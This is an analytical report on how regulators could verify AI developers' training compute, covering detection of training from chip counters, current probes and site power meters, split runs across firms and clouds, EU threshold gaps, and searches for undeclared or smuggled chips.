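| Signal | Nine chip counters, once a second | Current into one chip, 10 million times a second | Power of the whole site, at least twice a second |
| Equipment needed | Tamper-proof counters and a secure channel to the verifier | A probe on each monitored chip | One fast power meter |
| What the verifier must trust | The chip's hardware and firmware | Its own probe | Its own meter |
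| Data | 1,404 real runs on up to eight chips | 930 real recordings of one chip | Entirely simulated |
| Result without concealment | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms |

The bottom row isn't a ranking, because each team used different workloads and only two of them report overall accuracy.

### Counters on the chip

The nine counters measure power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds, how busy the chip is and how much data moves in and out. None of them reveals the model or its training data. A snapshot isn't enough to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 configurations of other AI work, and in 35% of them the balance of calculation and memory traffic was within the range for training. Their classifier therefore uses changes in the readings over 30 seconds. It computes 166 statistics, such as how regularly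 the power draw repeats, and combines the votes of 400 decision trees to classify whether the chip is training.

They then ran five rounds in which they disguised training and retrained the classifier to detect it. The 20 kinds of disguise included slowing the chip, imitating other software and mixing training with inference. The classifier always recognised a disguise once it had learned from examples of it, so unfamiliar disguises are the better test. It detected 95% of unfamiliar disguises on average when the attacker had no inside knowledge, but between 43% and 87% when the attacker had studied how an earlier version worked. A regulator would be wise to keep the current version of its classifier secret.

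The classifier did better when a disguised run used several chips, detecting at least 99.6% of that training. This is reassuring because no frontier run fits on one chip. But the tests left out servers handling many users at once, which is the kind of inference a large AI company would declare.

Relying on the counters also requires trusting whoever controls the computer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no tamper-evident record of its use, and that a privileged host can reset or forge its counters. A cloud company that keeps control of the host could use the classifier on its customers' work today, but a regulator checking a developer that owns its chips would first need counters protected from tampering.

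### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoid this problem by measuring current outside the chip, where the developer's software can't alter the reading. Training is easiest to recognise when the chip updates the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't include. The update depends more on memory than on calculation, so the current briefly dips. Their classifier used five seconds of current readings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on.

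They also made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four methods that slowed it down, broke it up or mixed it with inference. For each method, they tested a classifier that had learned only from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training for three methods and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the parameter update raised detection for the fourth method to at least 98%.

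The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. On the same chips, a 30-day run would take about 42 to 97 days, so the developer would have many more chip-hours to explain.

One weakness is that the "inference" in these recordings consisted only of reading prompts, and writing answers loads a chip differently. Small differences in workload can matter a lot. Kimpson tried two versions of the classifier on separate recordings from the same type of chip. One version caught all three runs that hid training beside inference, but it also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed one of the hidden runs entirely.

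Kimpson's own method records the current while the chip does its declared work, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. It detected all 188 hidden bursts of training that the test scored, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the chip was idle for most of that time and was serving for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour during serving.

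The verifier must also supervise the original recording, because a developer that trains a model during it can keep the monitor from detecting training later. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, so a harmless non-AI program would also set it off.

### A meter for the whole site

Fitting probes to 50,000 chips would be a lot of work, so a single meter on the site's supply is an attractive alternative. The difficulty is that the rhythm of training drifts. One overheating chip can delay all the others, for instance. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method for following a drifting signal from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces and looks for a frequency that stays strong from one piece to the next without changing much. The score is

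V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(k_j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

where N is the number of pieces, k_j is the frequency chosen for piece j, counted in steps of a sixteenth of a cycle per second, and L measures how far that frequency stands out from the others in the same piece. The second sum penalises jumps. The program finds the sequence of frequencies with the highest score, and a score above about 0.91 triggers an alarm. One simulated trace of inference scored 0.73.

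The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Electricity bills are therefore too infrequent to use, and so are the readings from some of the monitoring operators already have. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), an operator's account of a large training cluster, describes a system that reads the building's power equipment every three seconds at best.

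Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of hiding training's rhythm. Seven hid less than a quarter of the five-minute windows. The eighth, which made the amount of work vary widely from step to step, hid up to 73%.

But training runs last much longer than five minutes, so a verifier can combine evidence from many windows. For each window, it finds p, the share of known inference windows that score at least as high, and calculates 1/(2√p). It multiplies the results together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row are enough to raise an alarm. A typical inference window, with p = 0.5, multiplies it by about 0.7, so occasional high scores during inference are unlikely to build up to a false alarm.

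This method detected at least 87% of the disguised runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate set at 0.1% per run. Nearly all of the remaining runs would probably have gone undetected however long the verifier watched.

Uneven steps also make training less efficient. In tests on a model with 30 million parameters, the most effective disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%, and a less effective version increased it by 267%. If the 93% increase applied to the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP run in the earlier examples, the developer would need 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and have another 6.7 million chip-hours to explain. But nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a model thousands of times larger.

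All the detection results come from simulated power data. The training signals follow a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which they based on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues had to design the inference signals themselves and haven't compared them with real ones.

The method also searches only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. DeepSeek-V3's training steps each took 19.9 seconds, a cycle too slow for the method to detect, although there may have been faster cycles within each step. A verifier could search for slower cycles by analysing longer pieces of the recording.

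Power smoothing is a bigger worry, because developers have honest reasons to do it. The operator of the 100-megawatt cluster installed smoothing software to protect the grid and its own equipment. The software completely removed the training pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%, so a developer may be able to hide the pulses while losing far less than 93% of performance. Batteries could also smooth the power draw. The verifier could then move its meter between the battery and the chips, but that wouldn't help if the chips themselves draw power evenly. A regulator relying on site meters would at least need developers to disclose any smoothing.

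### When honest machines trigger alarms

At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06%, 10,000 machines running only inference would produce about 306 flags in a single 30-second window. Checking every window would produce about 880,000 a day, more than any regulator could investigate.

A flag is less likely to be correct when fewer machines are training. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 machines are secretly training. The classifier would flag about 99 of them along with 303 honest machines, so about three in four flags would be wrong. But a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100s for several weeks, so a verifier looking for a run of that size can ignore isolated flags and watch for thousands of chips that are flagged repeatedly.

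Repeated flags are weaker evidence of training than they seem, because machines running the same software will tend to trigger the same error. A detector could therefore wrongly flag a whole cluster of servers. If errors were random, a machine that isn't training a model would have only about a 1 in 35,000 chance of being flagged three times in a row. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of work that don't train a model, including inference with regularly timed requests and a repetitive non-AI program. Their classifiers labelled each kind as training at least 97% of the time. Before relying on a detector, a verifier should test it at the same site on work that the verifier has confirmed is inference.

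If the verifier knows a classifier's false-alarm rate, it can use the flags to check the developer's totals rather than to judge individual machines. In the reconciliation example, the developer hid 30 million hours of training among the 70 million it booked as inference. In 200 randomly chosen windows from those 70 million hours, the chip-counter classifier would flag about 88, compared with about six if the developer were honest. That difference would show that the declaration was false without anyone investigating each flag. But if the developer had hidden only 0.8 million hours, enough to bring the example run up to the European threshold, the expected number of flags would rise from six to eight, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

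### Reinforcement learning and unsynchronised training

A detector can also mislabel reinforcement learning as inference, because much of the work is generating answers. For its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using 20 servers to generate answers and eight to update the parameters. The eight spent 75% of their time waiting for answers. Even a detector that correctly identified what each server was doing would label 20 of the 28 as inference and miss most of the job. Reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter model used about 14 times as much compute for inference as for updating the parameters.

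The updates could still reveal the run if the same chips alternate between writing answers and updating parameters. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate phases with different power needs. Newer systems overlap the phases to save time. The asynchronous systems that *AReaL-Hex* (2025) describes write answers and update the model in parallel, and *CTRL* (2026) does both on the same chips at once. A developer may choose such a system without intending to hide anything. None of the three detector studies reports a test on reinforcement learning, so the detection rate for it is unknown.

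Training can also lack a common rhythm if groups of chips work at their own pace and share results on a looser schedule. Kimpson and colleagues exclude such training from their main claims. In a side experiment on a simulated unsynchronised run, one classifier detected every trace, while two others detected 59% and 47%. Detectors on individual chips should work better, because each chip still has to calculate and apply updates. This is only a guess for large runs, since the tests on real hardware used at most eight chips.

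### Training hours are not FLOP

Detecting training is not enough to determine the total FLOP, which also depends on utilisation. Depending on its utilisation, the example run could fall on either side of the European threshold. Detection also does not show whether the chips were working on a run the developer had declared.

Total energy use doesn't reliably show how much compute a developer used if the developer is trying to deceive. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that, in the worst case, power readings from A100 chips couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format. It fell to about 6% under the tightest restrictions the paper considered, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work.

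## Adding up runs split across companies and cloud providers

A power meter covers only one site and a probe covers only one chip, so a developer that splits a training run across several sites, accounts or companies may look like an ordinary customer at each. Splitting a run to keep every part below a reporting threshold is called compute structuring.

The compute used to train one model can be split across several clouds rented by one company, across several companies linked by ownership or contract, or between a firm that trains a base model and another that trains it further. The EU's rules add up compute from different clouds and usually include contractors' work. But they do not always add a base model's compute to that of another firm's later training, even when the total passes the threshold.

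### One developer, several clouds

The European rules count a model's training compute regardless of who owned the chips. In the example run, a developer that rents 2,500 chips from each of four clouds has used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as if it had rented all 10,000 from one. If the clouds offer different chips, the hardware formula in the European Commission's guidelines uses a weighted average of their peak speeds.

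Splitting a run across cloud providers can defeat a reporting rule that applies to the providers, though not one that applies to the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that Executive Order 14110 directed the government to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. A provider that hosts a quarter of a run may not realise that it has anything to report. The order is no longer in force, but a verifier who asks only one provider for its records has the same problem.

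### Affiliates and contractors

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must count the compute that contractors use to train the model on its behalf, as well as its own. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission decides case by case.

The guidelines have no rule for affiliates, so the compute of two subsidiaries isn't added up merely because they have the same parent. It depends on whether one acts on the other's behalf. In the FAQ of its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission (2025) says that contracts are only one factor in deciding who the provider is. Another, according to the guidelines, may be who controls the parameters. Considering more than contracts seems right, because a group could easily write one declaring its subsidiaries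 independent. An official would also want to see the payments and the record of who could access the parameters.

California's SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's when deciding whether the developer has passed $500 million a year. It has no similar clause for the 10^26 compute threshold, so a group that divided a run among subsidiaries could at least argue that none of them had passed it. The same argument will probably come up under New York's similar RAISE Act.

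Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. Their accounting rules exempt open resources released by others, so without this provision one partner could publish a half-trained model and the other could continue training it without counting the first half. But their definition depends on a contract, so it wouldn't cover two firms with an informal understanding. The European test of whether one party acts on another's behalf is more flexible but harder to apply.

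### When another firm continues the training

Suppose one firm trains a base model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second firm trains it further with another 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines count the compute used to produce any parameters a model starts from. The finished model's total is therefore 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but it's much less clear who has to report it.

The Commission treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified version only if the model changes significantly. The usual sign of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

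| The second firm | Line for becoming the provider | Who must report 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the first firm's behalf | None needed | The first firm |
| Is independent and knows the base model's compute | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | Apparently nobody |
| Is independent and can't know or estimate it | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | The second firm, which can't calculate the total |

If the second firm knows how much compute was used to train the base model, its own 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP falls just under the cutoff for counting as a provider. The first firm's model is below the threshold, and that firm didn't do the later training.

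Perversely, the second firm has a duty to add the base model's compute to its own only if it doesn't know that figure, and then it can't carry out the duty. Without the figure, the fixed threshold applies, and the firm's own compute is 87 times that threshold, so it becomes the provider. If it could estimate the base model's compute well enough to see that the total passed 10^25, it could also apply the one-third rule and would no longer be a provider.

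The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an earlier draft, would have closed this gap. It required the modifier to add the two figures if the base model was below the threshold and the modifier knew the base model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The second firm would then have had to report 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission reasoned that nobody would have assessed such a base model for systemic risk. That is still true, but the final guidelines omit the rule. Restoring it would be the simplest fix.

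The gap is fairly narrow. If a base model took C FLOP to train, a modification using up to a third of that compute brings the total to at most 4C/3, which exceeds 10^25 only if C is above 7.5 × 10^24. For smaller base models, any modification that takes the total over the threshold also makes the modifier a provider. The largest total that can fall in the gap is about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP.

Within that range, small errors can change the outcome. If the base model had really used 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third would be 2.87 × 10^24 and the second firm would be a provider. The two firms would therefore gain if the first slightly *overstated* its compute, whereas verifiers normally look for understatement. With the 30% margin allowed for estimates, the one-third threshold could fall anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so an official needs the base model's records to determine whether the second firm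 is a provider.

The Commission could still argue that taking a model past 10^25 FLOP is itself a significant change in its systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative. It could also designate the model because of its capabilities. But a firm in this position would certainly quote the Commission's General FAQ, which says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

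Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, identifies another gap in the guidelines, which don't specify whether to add up the compute from successive modifications. Three rounds of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP would bring the example model to 1.77 × 10^25 FLOP, though each round uses less than a third of the original training compute. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total in case the Commission counts the rounds together.

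The guidelines also don't specify who is responsible for a modification below one third. Orrick infers that the original provider is, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. If so, the original provider could be responsible for training it didn't do and may never hear about, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell it. Orrick recommends contracts that require the modifier to report its changes and allow audits. These contracts would also help a verifier by showing what each firm knew and when. An open model may have no such contract, and the developer could lose its open-source exemption if it adds restrictions to the licence.

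*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the decision on changes in the model's behaviour. This would suit modifications that greatly change what a model can do with little compute, but a firm couldn't know before training whether it would become a provider.

### Counting what a model inherits

Even a correct sum can understate a model's capability, because building on an existing model saves compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to save compute by building on existing models and proposes changes to the thresholds. The paper assumes Executive Order 14110 is in force, so its US proposals would now need a different law, but its reasoning applies to any compute threshold.

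**Fine-tuning.** They would count fine-tuning toward the American threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They derive this figure from published data on how a language model's prediction error falls as compute rises. Because the error varies by about 1% by chance, they look for a 2% improvement to be 95% sure that it is real. By the scaling law they use, this takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times as much compute, a 14.4% increase, which they round up to 15%.

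If the EU lowered the one-third threshold to 15%, the second firm's training in the example would count, since it added 32%. The gap would shrink to base models above 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP and totals of up to 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting several rounds together would also settle Orrick's question about successive modifications.

The 15% figure is less convincing as a measure of when a model gains new abilities. It describes additional ordinary training, whereas fine-tuning uses selected data. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The figure works better for separating disguised retraining from routine fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Some limit of this kind is necessary because the public model library Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's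 Llama models at the end of 2024.

**Model reuse.** A developer can also use an existing model to help train a new one. Besides distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos discuss two techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained model guides a new one, which may outperform it. In one experiment, the new model needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier models to speed up the training of a new one. Reincarnation reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier model, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it.

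They propose that the duties apply to the new model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Alternatively, the threshold for reused models could be ten times lower, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. A tenfold reduction seems too large for a general rule, since in one comparison they present, the best distilled models used 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. They estimated that, at the time of writing, fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10^24 FLOP, but acknowledge that these techniques are cheap enough for that number to grow quickly.

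In **model expansion**, the developer puts the parameters of a small trained model inside a larger one and trains the larger model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos found reductions in training compute of 20% to 76% in earlier research. They propose lowering the European threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP to be cautious.

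A second firm that expands someone else's model will often become the provider of the expanded model under the one-third rule. In one experiment, training the small model took only 1% of the total compute, so the expansion used about 99 times as much as the original training. The Commission would then add the compute from both stages. That total would still leave out the compute the developer saved by expanding a smaller model.

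Adjusting the threshold for each technique makes verification harder, because it gives the developer a reason to hide the technique as well as the compute. For example, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would be below the normal threshold but above the one for expanded models, so the official would have to find out where its parameters came from.

### What exposes a split run

Compute structuring hides the size of a training run only while nobody connects its parts. A verifier can connect them through the customer, the money, the model's parameters or the network.

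**Customer identification** comes first, because compute used through separate accounts can't be added up until someone knows who is behind them. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to verify and record the identity of domestic as well as foreign customers that use frontier-scale compute. They would extend the requirement to companies with their own data centres, so that an AI developer couldn't avoid it by calling its use internal.

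**Billing** can reveal a common payer. At $2 per chip-hour, the example run costs $14.4 million. Split equally among four clouds, it becomes four bills of $3.6 million, none of them unusual. But if one company pays all four, the full amount appears in its accounts. If subsidiaries pay, the verifier can look for transfers from the same parent. The developer's books may be easier to get than the clouds' records, because the AI Office may lack clear authority over the latter. Billing alone can't prove that the four clouds were used to train the same model, because a large company has many reasons to rent chips.

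**Shared parameters** are much stronger evidence that two jobs belong to the same run. If a checkpoint saved by a job at one cloud is identical to the starting point of a job at another, the second job continued the first. A verifier can compare hashes of the two files without seeing the parameters. When the files are missing, Li's test for shared wrong answers may still show that the finished models are related. This also works between companies that claim to have no connection, although a match doesn't show that they split a run if both started from the same open model.

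**Traffic between sites** depends on how the developer divided the run. If several sites train the model at the same time, they have to keep combining their updates. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. If the example run processes 60 million tokens per step, it needs 250,000 steps, or about one every ten seconds. To exchange full updates at every step, each site would have to send about 20 gigabytes a second for a month, or 50 million gigabytes in total. Exchanging them once every 100 steps would cut the total to 500,000 gigabytes, which is still a regular flow between supposedly unrelated sites.

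If the sites take turns, they only need to transfer a checkpoint each time the work moves. That might be a few thousand gigabytes at most, which looks like a backup. Low traffic between sites is therefore good evidence that they didn't train a model at the same time, but it does little to rule out training in stages. To detect stages, the verifier should examine the checkpoint from which each site started.

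### Pooling the clouds' records

Heim and colleagues argue that oversight can focus on a few companies. Training an advanced model takes data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips, and the most advanced work happens at or with the largest cloud and technology companies, known as hyperscalers. A developer trying to hide a frontier run would therefore have few providers that could host it.

This argument is more convincing for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP than for the European one of 10^25. At 35% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100 chip-hours, or 100,000 chips for more than a month. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth of that, and a quarter of that run would need 2,500 chips for the same period, which a much smaller provider could supply. If the developer can divide a run this way, it matters less how many companies could host the whole run.

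Each provider also sees only its own part of the run. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could use billing and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a model and how much compute it uses. But a provider that did this perfectly would still report only 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP for its quarter of the example run. It can't know about the other three quarters, and competitors can't be expected to compare customer lists.

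Pooled reporting would solve this by having every provider send its records to one body, which would add up the chip-hours for each customer and its affiliates. How well this works depends on the reporting threshold. Suppose providers report every customer that uses at least 0.8 million H100 chip-hours in a year, enough for about 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation. A developer trying to hide a 10^25 FLOP run within that year would have to divide it among at least 11 providers. It would then have to explain at least 11 contracts, and send more traffic or transfer more checkpoints between sites.

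Pooling these records would reduce customers' privacy. A customer would pass that threshold by spending $1.6 million, so the pool would include many companies that are far from training a frontier model. Halving the threshold would force a dishonest developer to use twice as many providers, but it would also bring in more of these customers. Even without code or data, the records would show how much each company spends, which clouds it uses and when it may be preparing a large model. This information would be very useful to competitors if it leaked.

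The body could limit the damage by collecting only the account's legal owner, the type of chip, the hours and the dates. Officials would see a customer's name only if the combined total was high enough for a run near the threshold, and the body would delete the other records after a fixed period. That period would have to be longer than a training run, or a developer could keep its total low by training so slowly that the early records were deleted before the run ended.

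A high total would still only be a reason to ask questions. Two companies with the same owner may be training unrelated models, and adding up their chip-hours would make them look like one large developer. Companies that cooperate without common ownership would stay separate in the pool, so the verifier would need the parameters or the traffic to connect them. If providers abroad didn't contribute to the pool, a developer could hide part of its run by using them.

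## Finding chips that were not declared

Most of the checks so far, including pooled cloud records, cover only chips that somebody has reported. Suppose the developer in the earlier examples declares 50,000 H100s but has another 10,000. It could account honestly for every hour on the declared chips while the undeclared chips performed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter, at 35% utilisation.

The missing hardware might be a cluster that the developer owns and left off its list, capacity lent by a partner or investor, smuggled chips, or small groups of chips at many sites. It needn't be large. In a year, about 920 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and 9,200 can perform 10^26, the American one. A search that only finds clusters of at least 10,000 chips would therefore work fairly well for the American threshold, but could miss a developer that takes a year to reach the European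 one. Few developers would want to wait that long, though, because their competitors would have better models by then.

### Comparing sales with the developer's list

The easiest search compares the developer's asset register with records from chip makers, server makers and customs offices of who bought or imported chips. If those records show that the developer acquired a chip that is not in its register, the developer should be able to show that it resold, returned or scrapped the chip.

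Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is the best-known example of a mismatch. It imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to customs data reported by Thairath Online. *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling to China, reports that Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as equivalent to 111,000 H100s because most of them are newer and faster, so a verifier needs to know the type of each chip as well as the number. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed the problem through a rougher comparison, between the imports and the capacity of the data centres that Megaspeed had disclosed. None of this proves where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none of them.

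With complete sales records, this comparison could reveal a single missing server, but public records reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought in about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that had reached Hong Kong and China over three years. At $25,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 540 chips. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, partly because it could count only chips that the documents named.

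Even complete sales records may not help if the chips went to a buyer that the verifier doesn't connect with the developer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Southeast Asian company. Prosecutors allege that false documents named this company as the end user, and that servers worth at least $510 million went on to China within a few weeks in 2025. A verifier who looked up the final user in the manufacturer's sales records would find nothing. It would have to start with the intermediary and check where its servers were, because any missing chips may be part of another company's undeclared cluster.

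### How many chips have gone missing

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range for this estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

It combined two estimates. The first started with alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised this to about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers that journalists had found by the number of chips each was likely to sell, then added an allowance for sales that bypassed dealers. This gave about 700,000.

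The first estimate depends heavily on Epoch AI's guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling. It also depends on two cases, Megaspeed and the $2.5 billion of servers, which make up almost 90% of the alleged total. Epoch AI treated them as separate, but the U.S. Department of Justice now alleges in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that the defendants in the server case diverted equipment partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. If some of the same chips appear in both cases, Epoch AI counted them twice.

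An earlier study by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000. Epoch AI borrowed much of its method for estimating dealers' sales from CNAS, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would be if they were independent.

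Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is large compared with what a single training run needs. One per cent of 660,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks. But the chips are spread among many buyers. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and 300 H100s would take three years to perform that much computation.

These figures measure smuggling, which overlaps only partly with underreporting. A developer could use smuggled chips and still report its training compute correctly, or leave lawfully bought chips off its list. No comparable estimate exists for lawfully bought chips that go undeclared.

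### Checking serial numbers

A verifier can also visit the declared machines and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's records. This can reveal the substitution of even one server, or a machine that two companies have both declared. Visits cost more than comparing sales records because somebody has to get to the machines.

The server case shows why reading labels isn't enough. According to court records described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the server maker's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. The Department of Justice alleges that these were non-working replicas, that the real servers had already gone to China, and that the defendants later used some of the replicas for a government inspection. If each real server held eight H100s, together they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days. One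 defendant pleaded guilty in November 2026, another has pleaded not guilty, and a third remains at large.

An inspector should therefore switch on a random sample of servers, read the identity stored in each chip and run a short calculation whose answer and speed are known. A replica would fail these checks immediately. Inspecting all of a company's sites on the same day would also prevent the company from counting the same machines twice.

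Chips could also report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip exchanges messages with servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. The verifier wouldn't have to visit the site, and the method needn't reveal the exact address. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

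A proposed American law, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, written attestations or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that verification was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia, which is a member of the association, put nothing in writing and didn't comment on the report. Written attestations would add little to a compute audit, because they are another statement from the company under suspicion.

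### Borrowed clusters and financing documents

A developer can give a complete and truthful list of the chips it owns and still leave out a cluster it borrowed. An investor might provide computing time instead of cash, or a partner might lend the developer its chips overnight. The list should therefore cover every chip the developer used or had a right to use, whoever owns it. Leaving out borrowed chips would then make the list false, rather than just ambiguous.

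Borrowed chips may not produce an ordinary invoice, so the verifier should ask for investment agreements, partnership contracts and board papers, which ought to describe anything as valuable as a large cluster. It can then apply chip-hour reconciliation to the lender. If the lender says it used 5,000 chips for its own research in a month when the developer's engineers had accounts on them, the verifier should ask both companies to explain the overlap.

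Financing documents also help find clusters that the developer owns. At $25,000 a chip, 10,000 H100s cost $250 million, not counting the building and other equipment. A company would usually need a loan, a lease or a visible amount of its own cash for that. A lender that takes the chips as security will want a list of them, and an insurer will want to know where they are. Landlords know who rents the space and how much power the tenant ordered.

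Small clusters are much harder to find in these documents. Buying 920 H100s costs about $23 million, and renting enough H100 time for 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million at $2 an hour. A large technology company could spend either amount without taking out a separate loan or listing the expense separately in its published accounts. A verifier could still find the spending in the company's internal purchase orders, if it had access to them and the company itself paid rather than an affiliate.

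### When a site uses too much electricity

An undeclared cluster at a declared site adds to the electricity bill. Suppose a site draws 30 megawatts (MW) on average and the developer declares 10,000 H100s there. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers, networking and cooling, the declared chips should draw about 14 MW:

- Unexplained power: 30 − 14 = 16 MW
- Chips it could supply: 16,000 kW / 1.4 kW = about 11,400

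Those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month. There could also be more of them. If each chip draws 1.14 kilowatts, which is closer to the earlier measurements of working H100 servers, the declared chips would use 11.4 MW and the remaining power could supply about 16,000 undeclared chips.

The calculation shows only that the site uses power for something other than the declared chips. This could have several innocent explanations, most of which are easy to test.

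| Explanation | Could it account for 16 MW? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Other tenants or ordinary servers use the same supply | Yes | Read the meter for each hall and compare it with leases and equipment lists |
| The meter also covers another building | Yes | Trace the supply and meter the buildings separately |
| Cooling is inefficient | Hardly: it would have to use more power than the computers | Meter the cooling and compare hot and cold weeks |
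| The declared chips are a newer type that draws more | Partly: at 2 kW each, they would explain 6 MW | Read the chip type from the machines |
| Contractors are testing new equipment | Yes, for a few weeks | Check the work schedule and see whether the load stops |

A newer type of chip would explain part of the electricity gap, but it wouldn't entirely clear the developer, which would then have to recalculate its training compute with a higher peak speed.

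If the explanations conflict, the developer could switch off the declared servers for an hour. It would lose 10,000 chip-hours, worth about $20,000 at $2 each. If the site still drew 16 MW, the verifier would know that this load came from other equipment and could trace the cables to it. The pattern of that load over time might show whether it came from training.

Total electricity use is a poor way to find small clusters at large sites. The difference between 1.14 and 1.4 kilowatts per chip can hide roughly 2,000 extra chips at a site with 10,000, and 20,000 at a site with 100,000. Better measurements of the declared machines would narrow that range. A monthly average can also hide chips that ran for only a few days, so the verifier should ask for daily figures.

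If the developer didn't declare a site, the verifier has to find the building first. Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment and electrical substations. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 MW and be hard to disguise. But 920 H100s need only 1.3 MW and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. At around 10,000 chips, an image might suggest a data centre without revealing whether it contained AI chips.

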